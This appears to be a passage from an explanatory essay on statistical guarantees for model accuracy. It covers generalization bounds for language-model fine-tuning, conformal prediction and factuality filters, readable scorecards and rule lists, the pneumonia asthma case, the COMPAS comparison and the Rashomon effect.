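The most useful guarantees of this kind so far concern whether a model's answers are correct. *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu, Alur and Kang, July 2026) bounds the accuracy of a language model after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which developers now widely use to improve reasoning. In this method, the model answers a prompt such as a mathematics problem, a program checks the answer and gives a reward, and training makes rewarded answers more likely.

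The theorem covers the update, meaning the change that training makes to an existing base model. Suppose the update takes C bits to describe, there are m training prompts, and the model answers each of them n times. If rewards run from 0 to 1, then with probability at least 1 − δ:

average reward on new prompts ≥ average reward on training prompts − (1 + 1/√n) × √((C ln 2 + 2 ln C + ln(2/δ)) / 2m)

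Most of this bound is the same as the compression bound. The term 2 ln C accounts for the need to state the description's length. The factor with n appears because a language model picks its words partly at random, so its average reward on a prompt is itself an estimate. Zhu and colleagues treat the random numbers behind those picks as if they had been drawn before training. The prompt, the random numbers and the update then fully determine the answer, and Hoeffding's inequality applies to the rewards.

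The penalty below is for 10,000 prompts, 95% confidence and enough answers per prompt to make the factor with n practically 1.

| Size of the update | Penalty |
|---|---|
| 100 bits | 6 points |
| 1,000 bits | 19 points |
| 7,726 bits | 52 points |
| Ten million 16-bit weights, uncompressed | about 7,400 points |

The bound is vacuous for any update larger than roughly 29,000 bits, which is less than four kilobytes. An ordinary update is far bigger, so Zhu and colleagues used three stages to produce a smaller one. First they trained a "teacher" in the normal way, with a large update. Next they trained a "student", a copy of the same base model whose update had only 3,984 adjustable numbers. The student wrote answers, and they scored each token using the teacher's probabilities. Finally they rounded each of the 3,984 numbers to one of five values and compressed the result. The finished updates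 took between 3,426 and 7,987 bits. The teacher's size doesn't weaken the bound, because the theorem holds for all possible updates at once, however the final one was found.

The base model was Qwen3.5-4B, an open model with four billion parameters. Zhu and colleagues trained it separately on mathematics, programming, general knowledge and database queries, with 438,908 to 2.5 million prompts for each. The students kept 84–97% of their teachers' accuracy. The guaranteed accuracy was 9 to 51 percentage points above the base model's measured accuracy, and 6 to 11 points below the student's own. In mathematics, for example, the update took 7,726 bits and there were 456,285 problems, which gives a penalty of 8.6 points. Measuring the student's accuracy on a random sample of 4,096 of those problems added another 2.2 points.

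This result is a real guarantee about a language model, which theorems of this type can now provide. It covers the compressed student's average accuracy on new prompts from the same source. It does not cover any single answer, or the teacher, which is the better model and the one a developer would rather use. Zhu and colleagues also point out that leading models are often orders of magnitude larger than theirs, and that nobody has shown that updates to such models can be compressed this far without losing accuracy.

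The theorem also assumes that the base model was fixed before anyone drew the training prompts. Qwen3.5 came out in February 2026, and the mathematics problems come from a collection published in 2024, so the base model may have already learned from some of them. If it did, it depends on the sample, and the 7,726 bits do not count everything that the student learned from the sample.

### What a bound adds to a held-out test

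Zhu and colleagues could have kept their 4,096 scored problems out of training. Their second theorem covers this case, and it has no terms for the size of the update because the update no longer depends on the problems used to score it. The margin in mathematics would have been 2.4 points instead of 10.9, and less than 1% of the training problems would have been held out. The same test would have certified the uncompressed teacher. It also works for prompts from a different source, if someone can supply some with checkable answers. When Zhu and colleagues tested each student on the three subjects it had not trained on, the guaranteed accuracy was higher than the base model's in nine of twelve cases.

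The older results show the same gap. Dziugaite and Roy's bounds were 16–22%, while a bound computed from held-out images was about 3%. For a user who only wants to know how often a finished model will be wrong, a fresh held-out test is better.

A compression bound has an advantage when the test data have been reused. If a builder adapts a model to yes-or-no feedback from 10,000 test cases, the margin is about 6 points after 100 rounds and 19 after 1,000. These margins match the penalties for updates of 100 and 1,000 bits, because each yes or no can add one bit of information about the test cases to the model, and both calculations count bits. A compression bound holds however many times the builder uses the same data, so it can be the better guarantee after many thousands of uses.

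It can also help when labelled examples are scarce. A lender, for example, waits two years for each outcome, but new applications arrive every day. Bazinet and colleagues use such unlabelled cases to certify a network without compressing it or adding noise. They train a second, simpler model that has a good bound, and count how often the two models disagree on the unlabelled cases. Whenever the original network is wrong, either the simpler model is wrong too or the two disagree, so the network's error rate cannot exceed the simpler model's error rate plus the rate of disagreement. For a CIFAR-10 classifier with a measured error of 5.8%, this gave a limit of 35% when the simpler model's guarantee came from compression. The tightest limit, 17%, still relied on a held-out test, with the simpler model fitted to a random part of the training data and tested on the rest.

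Many researchers instead want these bounds to explain why large networks work on new data at all. Bandyopadhyay and Ekbal (2026), in *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs*, derive a bound from patterns in a language model's internal activity. They concede that applying Hoeffding's inequality directly to the finished model would be "numerically tighter", but object that it gives "no structural insight". The objection has some merit, because a held-out test shows that a network trained on true digit labels works and one trained on random labels does not, while the PAC-Bayes bound also identifies a difference in how precisely their weights have to be specified. The bound does not explain why training finds a solution that needs less precision when one exists, which Dziugaite and Roy list as work still to do.

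Both the explanation and the test require i.i.d. data, so having both gives no more protection than having one if the source changes. A short description also doesn't make a model readable. The mathematics student's update takes up less than a kilobyte, but it consists of instructions for adjusting four billion other numbers, and nobody could work out from it how the student will answer a question.

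### A bound without probability

Every guarantee discussed so far assumes that old and new data are i.i.d. draws from one source. In *Separating Geometry from Probability in the Analysis of Generalization*, Raginsky and Recht (2026) object that nobody can verify this "even in principle". A lender can look at the loans on file, but the infinite population they supposedly came from is a theoretical construct. Recht also worked on the random-label experiment and the rebuilt ImageNet test set.

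This objection is slightly too strong, because people can sometimes make the assumption true. Zhu and colleagues used a computer to pick 4,096 problems at random from a list of 456,285, so they knew that the draw was random. But the objection does apply to the list itself, because people collected those problems wherever they could find them instead of drawing them at random from a larger population. The guarantee about "new prompts from the same source" therefore depends on imagining a source that would keep producing more of the same. Statistical tests can reveal that two batches of data differ, but passing such a test doesn't prove that next year's batch will match.

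Raginsky and Recht propose to leave probability out until the end. They start from two definite sets of data, the old and the new, and look for a statement of this form:

error on new data ≤ error on old data + dissimilarity between new and old

The technique comes from optimization, where mathematicians study how much a problem's solution changes when the problem changes slightly. Fitting a model is an optimization problem with data as its input, so replacing old data with new data changes the problem. If a small change to the problem can't change the solution much, the model fitted to the old data also applies to the new data.

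One of their results, which extends work from the 1950s, concerns models that fit their training data exactly, such as the smoothest possible curve through all the training points. For this curve, the theorem limits the average squared error on a set of new points to the product of two factors. The first measures how far a curve of a standard roughness can be from zero at the new inputs if it is zero at all the training inputs. It is small if the new inputs lie close to training inputs. The second measures how much rougher the smoothest curve has to become to pass through the new points as well.

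The inequality holds for any two data sets for which such curves exist, however the data arose. Someone who believes in i.i.d. sampling can add that assumption afterwards, and Raginsky and Recht show that the average of the dissimilarity term then reproduces the best known probabilistic results. The proof keeps the consequences of the data and the fitting method separate from assumptions about the future, so a user who doubts the i.i.d. assumption can see which term it affects.

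Raginsky and Recht say that any claim about new data still needs some assumption about what those data will be like. The subprime loans of 2004 show how much can depend on that assumption. For new borrowers with the same credit scores as earlier ones, a curve based on those scores would have had a small first factor. The changed relation between scores and defaults appears only in the second factor, which nobody can compute until the new borrowers have repaid or defaulted. The inequality would have been true in 2004, but a lender could not have used it as a warning.

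The approach also doesn't yet apply to the systems that prompted the debate. Raginsky and Recht note that some probabilistic arguments, including PAC-Bayes bounds, have no straightforward translation into their terms. The guarantees for language models therefore still depend on i.i.d. sampling.

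## Conformal prediction: answer sets with a guaranteed hit rate

Held-out tests and generalization bounds give an upper limit on how often a finished system is wrong. If that limit is too high, the user can only look for a better system. With conformal prediction, the user chooses the error rate first, and the method returns sets of candidate answers, such as "B or D", that are large enough to meet it. The method guarantees the sets' coverage, meaning how often they contain the right answer.

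### The procedure

Suppose a language model answers multiple-choice medical questions by giving each of six options a probability. A clinic wants sets of options that contain the right one 90% of the time. Split conformal prediction, the simplest version of conformal prediction, has four steps.

1. Collect 99 questions with known answers that played no part in training the model. These are the calibration cases.
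2. Score each case by how badly the model did, for example 1 minus the probability it gave to the right option. If the right option got 70%, the score is 0.3.
3. Sort the scores and take the 90th smallest as the cut-off. Say it is 0.85.
4. For a new question, score all six options as if each were the right one, and return every option that scores no more than the cut-off. Here, that means every option with a probability of at least 15%.

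If the model gives one option 75% and no other option more than 10%, the clinic gets a single answer. If the top three options have 40%, 30% and 20%, it gets all three.

With n calibration cases and an error allowance of α, the cut-off is the kth smallest score, where k is (n + 1)(1 − α), rounded up. For 99 cases and a 10% allowance, k = 100 × 0.9 = 90. At the same allowance, with fewer than nine cases, k is larger than n, so no kth score exists and the method has to return every option.

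The method also works when the answer is a number. *The limits of distribution-free conditional predictive inference* (Barber, Candès and colleagues, 2019) gives the example of a doctor who predicts how far a drug will lower a patient's blood pressure. The score is the distance between the prediction and the outcome, and the answer set is the interval of all values within the cut-off distance of the prediction.

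### Why the guarantee holds

The proof assumes only that the cases are exchangeable, meaning that every order of them is equally probable. I.i.d. data are exchangeable. Cases drawn from a shuffled list are exchangeable too, although they are not independent, because no case can be drawn twice.

The new question and the 99 calibration cases make 100 cases in total. The score of the new question's right option is unknown, but because the order of the cases carries no information, it is equally likely to have any rank among the 100 scores. It is therefore among the 90 smallest with probability 90%. When it is, at most 89 calibration scores lie below it, so it does not exceed the 90th smallest calibration score, and step 4 includes the right option. With n calibration cases, the coverage is at least 1 − α and, if no scores are tied, at most 1 − α + 1/(n + 1).

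Like Hoeffding's inequality, this argument doesn't depend on what is inside the model, so the method suits Su's case for treating opaque models statistically. The guarantee holds even if the model is terrible, so coverage is no evidence that the model is good, but the size of the sets is. For example, if the model gave every option a probability of one sixth, every set would contain all six options, which would satisfy the guarantee but be useless.

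A clinic can make its questions exchangeable by shuffling a list of 10,000 of them and having experts answer the first 99. The guarantee then applies to a question drawn from the other 9,901, but not to next year's questions.

The 90% is also an average over possible sets of calibration cases, but a clinic will probably draw one set and keep using it. The long-run coverage of the clinic's cut-off will typically differ from 90% by about 3 percentage points with 99 calibration cases, and by about 1 point with 999.

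### Average coverage and individual cases

Suppose 100 of every 1,000 questions concern rare diseases, and the sets contain the right answer for 60 of those 100 and for 840 of the other 900. Overall coverage is 90%, as guaranteed, but coverage for questions about rare diseases is 60%.

Each patient would prefer a guarantee that holds for people exactly like them. Earlier work by Vovk and by Lei and Wasserman showed that no method can give a useful guarantee of this kind without further assumptions about the data. If patients are described by continuous measurements, no calibration case matches a new patient exactly, so the data cannot rule out that people with exactly those measurements respond quite differently from people with similar ones. A method that guarantees coverage for almost every individual, whatever the source of the data, must give intervals of infinite average length.

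Barber and colleagues asked whether a weaker guarantee was possible, with 95% coverage in every group that makes up at least 10% of patients, however anyone defines the group. A crude way to get this is to give every patient a 99.5% interval. Even if all the misses, 0.5% of patients, fall in the same tenth of the population, the error rate there is 5%. But these intervals may be far too wide to be useful. Their main theorem shows that no method can do essentially better.

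Useful guarantees for individual groups are possible if someone names the groups in advance. A clinic that cares about rare diseases can calibrate on them separately and get 90% coverage there, provided it has enough such cases. Groups may also overlap. Useful intervals are then possible if the VC dimension of the collection of groups is small compared with the number of calibration cases in the smallest group. If the VC dimension is more than about twice the number of data points, the crude solution is again the best available. For a group that nobody named, the only guarantee is the average coverage across all cases.

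### Removing claims from a language model's answer

Conformal prediction doesn't work directly on free text, because nobody can score every possible biography of a politician, and a set of a thousand candidate biographies wouldn't be useful. *Language Models with Conformal Factuality Guarantees* (Mohri and Hashimoto, 2024) avoids both problems by treating a vague statement as a set of possibilities. For example, "Lincoln was born in Kentucky" is true if he was born in any town in the state. Deleting details from an answer therefore has the same effect as adding options to a set.

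In their system, GPT-4 writes an answer and splits it into separate claims. It then writes five more answers to the same question, and a claim's confidence score rises with the number of these answers that support it. For each calibration question, a person marks every claim as true or false. The question's score is the highest confidence of any false claim, since a filter has to cut that far to leave only true ones. The cut-off is a quantile of these question scores, as before, and the system deletes claims from new answers if their confidence falls below it. By the same argument about ranks, there is at least the chosen probability that no false claim remains.

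Mohri and Hashimoto tested this on 50 prompts from each of three collections. For short biographies, filtering raised the share of answers with no false claims from roughly a quarter to 80% and kept about half the claims. For mathematics problems, it raised the share by about 15 percentage points and removed a tenth of the claims. One problem asked for i⁵ + i⁻²⁵ + i⁴⁵, where i is the square root of −1. GPT-4 got the middle term wrong, and the filter deleted that step, so the reader had two correct terms and still had to work out the third.

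A step in a mathematical argument may also depend on a step that the filter has deleted, so *Conformal Language Model Reasoning with Coherent Factuality* (2025) requires the remaining claims to be coherent as well as true.

Cherian, Gibbs and Candès (2024), in *Large language model validity via enhanced conformal prediction methods*, set out to fix two faults in the original filter. One was that its guarantee held only on average across all questions. When they used the filter on biographies, its error rate varied with how many people had viewed the subject's Wikipedia page. Noh, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Multi-LLM Adaptive Conformal Inference for Reliable LLM Responses*, later measured this difference. With a target of 80%, the original filter achieved 85% for people with popular pages and 74% for people with little-viewed ones. Cherian and colleagues' version lets the cut-off depend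 on features of the question, which gives a guarantee for each group named in advance.

The filter also deleted too much. Cherian and colleagues trained a better confidence score by combining four existing ones, which raised the share of surviving claims from 24% to 39% at a 90% target. They also let the target vary. For a question about how often people need a shingles vaccine, a 90% guarantee required deleting nearly the whole answer, while a 63% guarantee left almost all of it intact. Their system picks a level for each question so that about 70% of the claims survive, and reports that level to the user. The reported levels ranged from 50% to 85% and were accurate. For example, between 70% and 80% of the answers labelled 70–80% were free of false claims. Noh and colleagues object that high-stakes uses need a fixed, low error rate. A doctor could not act on an answer with a 63% guarantee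 without checking it, but would at least know from the reported level that it needs checking.

### How much of the answer survives

Noh and colleagues compared three filters on medical questions at a 90% target, and all three met it. Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept 2% of the claims, Cherian and colleagues' kept 31%, and Noh and colleagues' kept 50%. At a 95% target, Noh and colleagues' filter kept 30%. It uses three language models to estimate the probability that each claim is true, multiplies the probabilities together as it adds claims, and stops when the product gets too low.

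These figures depend heavily on the material. At an 80% target, Mohri and Hashimoto's filter kept about half the claims in the biographies in their own study, but only 2% in Noh and colleagues' collection. The theorem guarantees that the filter meets its target, but not that much text will remain. The amount left depends on how many claims are false and how well the confidence scores identify them.

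The problem persists with a newer model that has access to documents. *Adaptive Retrieval, Selective Answers* (Rehman and Yeh, 2026) tested GPT-6 Luna with retrieval, in which a system searches for relevant passages and gives them to the model along with the question. The model could search further before answering. The test used 60 questions from each of three collections, and the figures are averages over 100 random splits of each collection into 30 calibration and 30 test questions.

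| Questions | Target | Answers with any text left | Claims kept | Fully supported, among answers with text left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HotpotQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 81% |
| | 90% | 80% | 62% | 89% |
| | 95% | 36% | 24% | 95% |
| Natural Questions | No filter | 100% | 100% | 65% |
| | 90% | 51% | 36% | 85% |
| | 95% | 17% | 11% | 89% |
| TriviaQA | No filter | 100% | 100% | 85% |
| | 90% | 74% | 70% | 89% |
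| | 95% | 51% | 43% | 96% |

An empty answer counts as a success because it contains no false claim. Out of 100 answers to Natural Questions, a set of real search-engine queries, 35 contained an unsupported claim before filtering. After filtering at the 95% target, only about 2 did, but 83 were empty, and 15 contained text with every claim supported. The guarantee held, since about 98 of the 100 counted as successes, but it applies to all answers together. Among the non-empty answers, the success rate was 89%.

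The small calibration set makes the losses worse. With 30 cases and a 95% target, the cut-off is the largest of the 30 scores, so one false claim made with high confidence can leave most of the answers empty. With several hundred cases, a few cases with such claims could score above the cut-off instead of setting it.

### Calibration on the wrong questions

Everything above assumes that new questions are exchangeable with the calibration questions. Lin, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Domain-Shift-Aware Conformal Prediction for Large Language Models*, tested what happens when they are not. They calibrated on multiple-choice questions from one subject and tested on another, for all 272 ordered pairs of 17 subjects, with a target hit rate of 90%. Each of the 16 models fell well short on some pairs, and several fell short on more than half. The models are old and small by current standards, but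 even with a better model, the proof would not apply to a subject that was not used for calibration.

One remedy is to give more weight to calibration cases that resemble the new ones. Lin and colleagues trained a classifier to tell the two subjects' questions apart, then weighted each calibration question by how much it resembled those from the new subject. This raised coverage for every model but also made the sets somewhat larger. Noh and colleagues tried a similar correction after calibrating their filter on easy medical questions and testing it on hard ones. With an 80% target, coverage in their three groups ranged from 65% to 77% without the correction and from 75% to 84% with it.

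Reweighting restores the full guarantee only if the weights are exactly right and the relation between questions and answers has not changed. The corresponding relation had changed for the subprime loans of 2004, so no reweighting of older loans by credit score would have fixed the prediction. Lin and colleagues prove a more general guarantee: coverage is at least 90% minus a penalty for how differently the scores are distributed on old and new questions. But computing the penalty requires the right answers to the new questions, and anyone who had those could calibrate on them directly.

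Factuality filters are just as sensitive to differences between calibration and test data. Chen, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Is Conformal Factuality for RAG-based LLMs Robust?*, calibrated a filter on claims by GPT-4 and used it on answers from smaller open models. The share of fully correct answers fell below the target, most severely in mathematics. When they replaced some of the true claims in the test answers with plausible falsehoods, the share dropped sharply. Replacing enough true claims in the calibration answers too brought the share back up to the target, but left many more answers empty. With too few replacements, the filter still missed its target by a wide margin.

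Chen and colleagues always gave the models a document that contained the answer, which made the task easier. In practice, the search may find the wrong document. *Two-Sided Conformal Evidence Sets for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2026) concludes that a failed search invalidates the premise of its method, and that a stricter threshold alone cannot compensate for an unreliable score. Defining the source of a public chatbot's prompts is also difficult, and without a definition nobody can draw calibration questions from that source.

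### What counted as correct

The guarantee depends on the calibration cases being marked correctly. If the person or program marking them accepts a false claim, the filter treats that claim as true. *Analyzing Uncertainty of LLM-as-a-Judge* (2025) likewise warns that bias in human judgements carries over into the calibrated result.

Mohri and Hashimoto labeled the claims themselves, using Google, because they had found many errors in earlier labels from hired workers. They also counted subjective claims as correct. Because checking by hand is slow, they used only 50 prompts per collection, and later studies mostly used language models to label claims. Cherian and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo to check whether a reference answer supported each medical claim. Physicians wrote 201 of the reference answers, but language models wrote many of the others. Chen and colleagues used GPT-5 nano and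 compared its labels with human ones.

In Rehman and Yeh's test, GPT-6 Luna wrote the answers, split them into claims and judged whether each claim had support. The 95% target therefore refers to the model's own judgments, and a mistake it makes in writing and then misses in checking counts as a supported claim.

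## Models simple enough to read

Held-out tests and conformal prediction work even if nobody knows what happens inside a model. An older way to justify relying on a formula is to read it and judge whether it makes sense.

### A scorecard for one person

*Stop Explaining Black Box Machine Learning Models for High Stakes Decisions* (Rudin, 2018) includes a scorecard for the risk that someone leaving prison will be arrested again within three years. An algorithm called RiskSLIM chose which facts to include and how many points to give each.

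| Fact | Points |
|---|---|
| Two or more prior arrests | +1 |
| Five or more prior arrests | +1 |
| A prior arrest under a local ordinance | +1 |
| Aged 18 to 24 at release | +1 |
| Aged 40 or over at release | −1 |

| Total | −1 | 0 | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Risk of arrest | 11.9% | 26.9% | 50.0% | 73.1% | 88.1% | 95.3% |

The scorecard is a logistic regression with whole numbers as coefficients. It predicts the probability of arrest as p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), where s is the total minus 1, so a total of 1 gives 50%. Each extra point multiplies the odds of arrest by e, about 2.7.

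A 22-year-old man with three prior arrests, one of them under a local ordinance, gets one point for having at least two arrests, one for the ordinance arrest and one for his age. His total of 3 corresponds to a risk of 88.1%.

A criminologist can check every line of this card against what is known about reoffending, and would notice at once if the card lowered the risk for a long record. If the card overestimates the risk for young people, its owner knows which line to correct. The man can contest his result. If the ordinance arrest belongs to someone else with the same name, he has two prior arrests and a total of 2, and his risk falls to 73.1%. He can also point to facts the card omits, such as a job waiting for him.

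None of this shows that 88.1% is the right figure. To find that out, someone has to follow people with a total of 3 and count how many are arrested.

### Simple formulas against expert judgement

Formulas like this are older than computers. *Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) describes a 1928 study of 3,000 offenders paroled in Illinois. The sociologist Burgess listed 21 facts about each man and counted how many were favourable. Three prison psychiatrists also made predictions. They were slightly better than the count at predicting who would succeed on parole but much worse at predicting who would fail, and they left many cases undecided.

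In 1954 the psychologist Paul Meehl reviewed about 20 such comparisons in a book, *Clinical Versus Statistical Prediction*. The formula did at least as well as the experts in every one. Grove and Meehl later counted 136 studies, on subjects from medical diagnosis to bankruptcy. The formula was clearly better in 64, about equal in 64, and clearly worse in 8, where "clearly" meant a difference at least as large as that between getting 50% and 60% of cases right. In most of the studies, the experts had all the formula's information and more.

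Dawes (1979), in *The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making*, showed that a formula can predict better than human judges even when its weights are not fitted to data. His department at the University of Oregon wanted to predict how professors would later rate its graduate students. The admissions committee's ratings had a correlation of 0.19 with the professors' (0 means no relation and 1 a perfect one), though that comparison covered only 23 of the 111 students. A regression that fitted weights to test scores, college grades and the selectivity of the college reached 0.38. When Dawes instead put the three measures on a common scale and weighted them equally, the correlation rose to 0.48. Weights fitted to a small sample partly reflect chance patterns in it, and Dawes reports that they need 15 or 20 cases per predictor before they beat equal weights. Across Grove and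 Meehl's 136 studies, however, formulas with fitted weights did best.

Dawes also describes 43 loan officers who predicted which of 60 firms would go bankrupt within three years. On average, their predictions were correct for 74% of the firms. Predictions based only on the ratio of a firm's assets to its liabilities were correct for 80%.

His explanation is that experts know what to look at but are bad at combining what they see. In one study, doctors coded features of biopsies from 193 patients with Hodgkin's disease, a cancer, and then rated how severe each case was. The ratings did not predict how long the patients lived, but a regression on the doctors' own codings did.

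The exact weights matter little as long as their signs are right. If X and Y are unrelated facts measured on the same scale, the formulas X + 2Y and 2X + Y produce scores with a correlation of 0.80. This helps anyone who has to build a formula from little data. But quite different weights can predict about equally well, so readers should be cautious about judging how much a fact matters in the world by the size of its coefficient.

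These studies are often cited in favour of simple models, and they do show that simple formulas deserve more trust than unaided experts. But their evidence is a record of correct predictions, which a held-out test supplies for any model. The studies did not measure whether being able to read the formula helped, and they compared the formulas with people, not with neural networks.

### What regulators ask of banks

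American bank regulators have made both kinds of check, reading and testing, routine. In April 2011 the Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC) issued guidance, known as SR 11-7, on managing the risk that a bank's models are wrong or misused. They and a third regulator replaced it on April 17, 2026, as the OCC's *Model Risk Management* (2026) announced. The OCC also withdrew its 1997 guidance on credit-scoring models.

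The Federal Reserve's new *Supervisory Guidance on Model Risk Management* keeps the main checks from 2011. Before using a model, a bank examines its "conceptual soundness", meaning whether its design, assumptions and choice of data make sense. The bank compares the model's outputs with what later happened, and keeps monitoring the model as products and clients change. Throughout, the bank needs "effective challenge" from people who know enough to criticize the model, are independent enough to do so honestly, and have the standing to get it changed.

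A reviewer can examine the conceptual soundness of a fourteen-coefficient loan predictor by reading it. For models where examining the theory is impractical, the regulators suggest interpretability measures or a comparison with other models. Reading is one of several accepted methods, and the regulators expect banks to test even the models they can read. Comparing outputs with outcomes would have exposed the subprime model of Rajan and colleagues, but up to two years late.

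The regulators state that the 2026 guidance sets no enforceable standards and that they will not criticize a bank for departing from it. They expect it to matter mostly to banks with more than $30 billion in assets. They exclude generative AI, which includes large language models, because they consider it "novel and rapidly evolving", and they leave each bank to work out suitable controls. The OCC said in April that the regulators planned to ask for information about banks' use of AI.

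### The pneumonia model

The best-known case for reading a model comes from a mid-1990s medical project described in *Intelligible Models for HealthCare* (Caruana, Lou and colleagues, 2015). Researchers wanted to predict which pneumonia patients were likely to die, so that hospitals could admit those patients and treat the rest at home. Neural networks gave the most accurate predictions. A less accurate method, which learned readable if-then rules, produced the rule that asthma lowers the risk of dying from pneumonia.

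The rule described a real pattern in the records. Hospitals usually sent pneumonia patients with asthma straight to intensive care, and the treatment worked so well that they died less often than other pneumonia patients. But a hospital that used the rule to decide whom to send home would have sent home patients who needed intensive care.

The researchers could have corrected how a neural network handled asthma, but they couldn't tell what other patterns of this kind the network contained, so they chose logistic regression instead. On one dataset, this lowered the AUC from 0.86 to 0.77. AUC is the probability that a model gives a higher risk to a randomly chosen patient who died than to a randomly chosen survivor, so guessing would score 0.5.

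A held-out test would not have exposed the asthma rule. The test patients with asthma had also gone to intensive care, so the rule predicted their survival correctly, and removing it would, if anything, have lowered the model's test score. But the records came from patients whose doctors had treated asthma as an emergency, while the model would help decide who got treated. The theorems behind held-out tests, generalization bounds and conformal prediction all assume there is no such difference between the records and the cases where the model is used.

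Caruana and colleagues fitted an additive model to one of the project's datasets, which had 46 facts about each of 14,199 patients. The model works like a logistic regression, except that each fact contributes through a curve instead of a single coefficient. For example, age contributes about −0.27 to the score for patients under 50, nothing at about 70, and +0.35 at 86. They also included ten terms for pairs of facts, such as age and cancer, and displayed these as coloured maps. A doctor can look at each of the model's 56 terms.

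They also fitted the same kinds of model to predict which patients would be back in hospital within 30 days. The table gives the AUC on held-out patients.

| Model | Pneumonia deaths | Readmission |
|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression | 0.843 | 0.752 |
| Additive model with pairs | 0.857 | 0.783 |
| Random forest (many decision trees) | 0.846 | 0.767 |
| Boosted trees | 0.849 | 0.784 |

On the pneumonia data, the readable additive model beat both kinds of tree ensemble. The neural networks of the 1990s had beaten logistic regression by about 0.02 on the same data, so they were roughly level with the additive model.

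The asthma pattern reappeared, but this time a doctor could delete the term or redraw it so that asthma raised the predicted risk. The curves also showed that chronic lung disease and a history of chest pain lowered the predicted risk, probably for the same reason. According to AAAS's *Intelligible Machine Learning for Critical Applications Such As Health Care*, the abstract of a later talk, the rule-based system of the 1990s had no rules about chest pain or heart disease. Reading its rules had therefore revealed only some of the problems in the data.

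Another curve showed no patients with heart rates between 40 and 120, because hospital staff had entered normal rates as zero.

Whether a pattern needs repair depends on the model's use, so readers need to know that use to interpret the model correctly. Caruana (2022), in *Friends Don't Let Friends Deploy Black Box Models*, points out that the unrepaired model suits a health insurer, because patients with asthma will continue to get intensive care and survive.

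The case has limits as evidence. Nobody ran the trial with the neural networks. Because the rules had picked up the asthma pattern, the researchers inferred that the networks had too. Readers caught the error because any doctor knows that asthma is dangerous, but a more plausible error would have looked fine to them. Reading a model can also raise a question without answering it. The curve for age jumps at 86, and Caruana and colleagues could not tell whether doctors treat people over 85 differently or the jump is an accident of the sample.

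### Rudin's argument and the COMPAS comparison

Rudin argues that developers should build readable models from the start for high-stakes decisions, and calls it a myth that this must reduce accuracy. Many developers would instead keep an opaque model and explain it with a second, simpler model that imitates it. Rudin argues that nobody should do this for high-stakes decisions, because if the imitation always matched the original, the original would be unnecessary. If it matches 90% of the time, it is wrong about one case in ten, and the user can't tell which.

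Her main example is COMPAS, a score that American courts use in bail and parole decisions. It takes more than 130 inputs, and its owner keeps the formula secret. Rudin compares it with a list that an algorithm called CORELS produced from records in Broward County, Florida:

- If the person is male and aged 18 to 20, predict an arrest within two years.
- Otherwise, if the person is 21 to 23 with two or three prior offences, predict an arrest.
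- Otherwise, if the person has more than three prior offences, predict an arrest.
- Otherwise, predict no arrest.

*Learning Certifiably Optimal Rule Lists for Categorical Data* (2017) reports that rule lists of this kind made correct predictions for 66.5% of people in the test data, compared with 66.0% for COMPAS. The difference could easily be due to chance.

CORELS looks for the list with the smallest value of

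training error + λ × number of rules

With λ at 0.005, a further rule must reduce the error by at least half a percentage point to be included. The algorithm also proves that no other list it could have built has a smaller objective value. This guarantee covers only the search, so the error on new people still has to be estimated with a test or limited by a generalization bound.

Short lists also leave less room for data-entry errors. If clerks mistype 1% of entries independently, about 73% of forms with 130 entries contain at least one mistake, against 3% of forms with three entries. Rudin adds that COMPAS does not count how serious the current offence is, and that many judges may not know this. The short list doesn't count it either, but anyone who reads the list can see that.

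People often read too much into the comparison, because COMPAS is not a product of machine learning. Rudin writes that experts designed it, and that its documentation suggests people could read it if the company published it. So the result shows that secrecy and 130 questions did not make COMPAS more accurate than the list. Both methods also misjudge about a third of people, and both had a much higher rate of false alarms for Black people than for white people. The list does not mention race, so people could find that gap only by counting the errors in each group, not by reading the list.

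Rudin's other examples do involve opaque learned models. When she helped predict failures in New York City's electrical grid, different algorithms differed in accuracy by at most 1% on a fixed dataset. Reading the results led the team to correct errors in the data, and the most accurate final models were short. In 2018 the credit-scoring company FICO ran a contest in which entrants had to build a black box that predicted loan defaults and then explain it. An additive model performed as well as the black boxes and won a prize. Rudin wrote that she had never found a high-stakes problem that required a black box. She suggested a law against using one wherever a readable model performs equally well.

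### Why an accurate simple model may exist

Rudin argues that accurate simple models turn up in so many fields because many datasets do not determine a single best model. The statistician Leo Breiman named this the Rashomon effect, after a film in which witnesses give conflicting accounts of the same event. Another possible explanation is that much of the world follows simple rules, an idea Rudin calls intriguing but does not rely on.

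*Interpretable Machine Learning* (2021) defines the Rashomon set as all the models in some class whose loss is within a small margin ε of the best one's:

loss(f) ≤ loss(best model) + ε

If the best model has an error of 30% and ε is one percentage point, the set contains every model with an error of 31% or less.

*On the Existence of Simpler Machine Learning Models* (2019) gives conditions under which such a set must include a simple model. Models can be thought of as points in a space where nearby points make similar predictions. If every complex model is within some distance δ of a simple one, and the Rashomon set contains a ball of radius δ centred on a complex model, then the ball also contains a simple model. That simple model is nearly as accurate as the best model because it is in the Rashomon set. A larger set has room for more such balls, and so for more simple models.

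*A Path to Simpler Models Starts With Noise* (2023) argues that the set is large because of noise, meaning outcomes that the recorded facts don't settle. For example, one of two borrowers with identical records may lose their job while the other keeps theirs. Noise makes a model's measured loss vary more from sample to sample, and complex models that fit the noise do badly on new data. An analyst who notices this switches to a simpler class of models, where a larger share of the models perform nearly as well as the best one.

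*Amazing Things Come From Having Many Good Models* (2024) argues that a simple model fitted to real, noisy outcomes need not lose accuracy, whereas one built to explain a black box by imitating it usually does, because it must reproduce every quirk of that particular model.

This argument depends on the Rashomon set being large, which has to be checked for each dataset. *Interpretable Machine Learning* suggests running several very different algorithms; if they all score about the same, the set is probably large. Rudin claims equal accuracy mainly for tables with meaningful columns, such as age or income. For images, she suggests networks that compare parts of a picture with parts of known examples, though readability is much harder to define for these networks than for a scorecard. Raw text has no meaningful columns, so the argument gives no reason to expect that a scorecard could replace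 a language model.

A reader also learns less from any one model when the Rashomon set is large, because another model with the same error rate may reach a different decision about the same applicant, for different reasons. Rudin sees this as freedom for experts to choose the model they find most sensible, but an applicant whom only the chosen model rejects might disagree.

### A contest to predict children's lives

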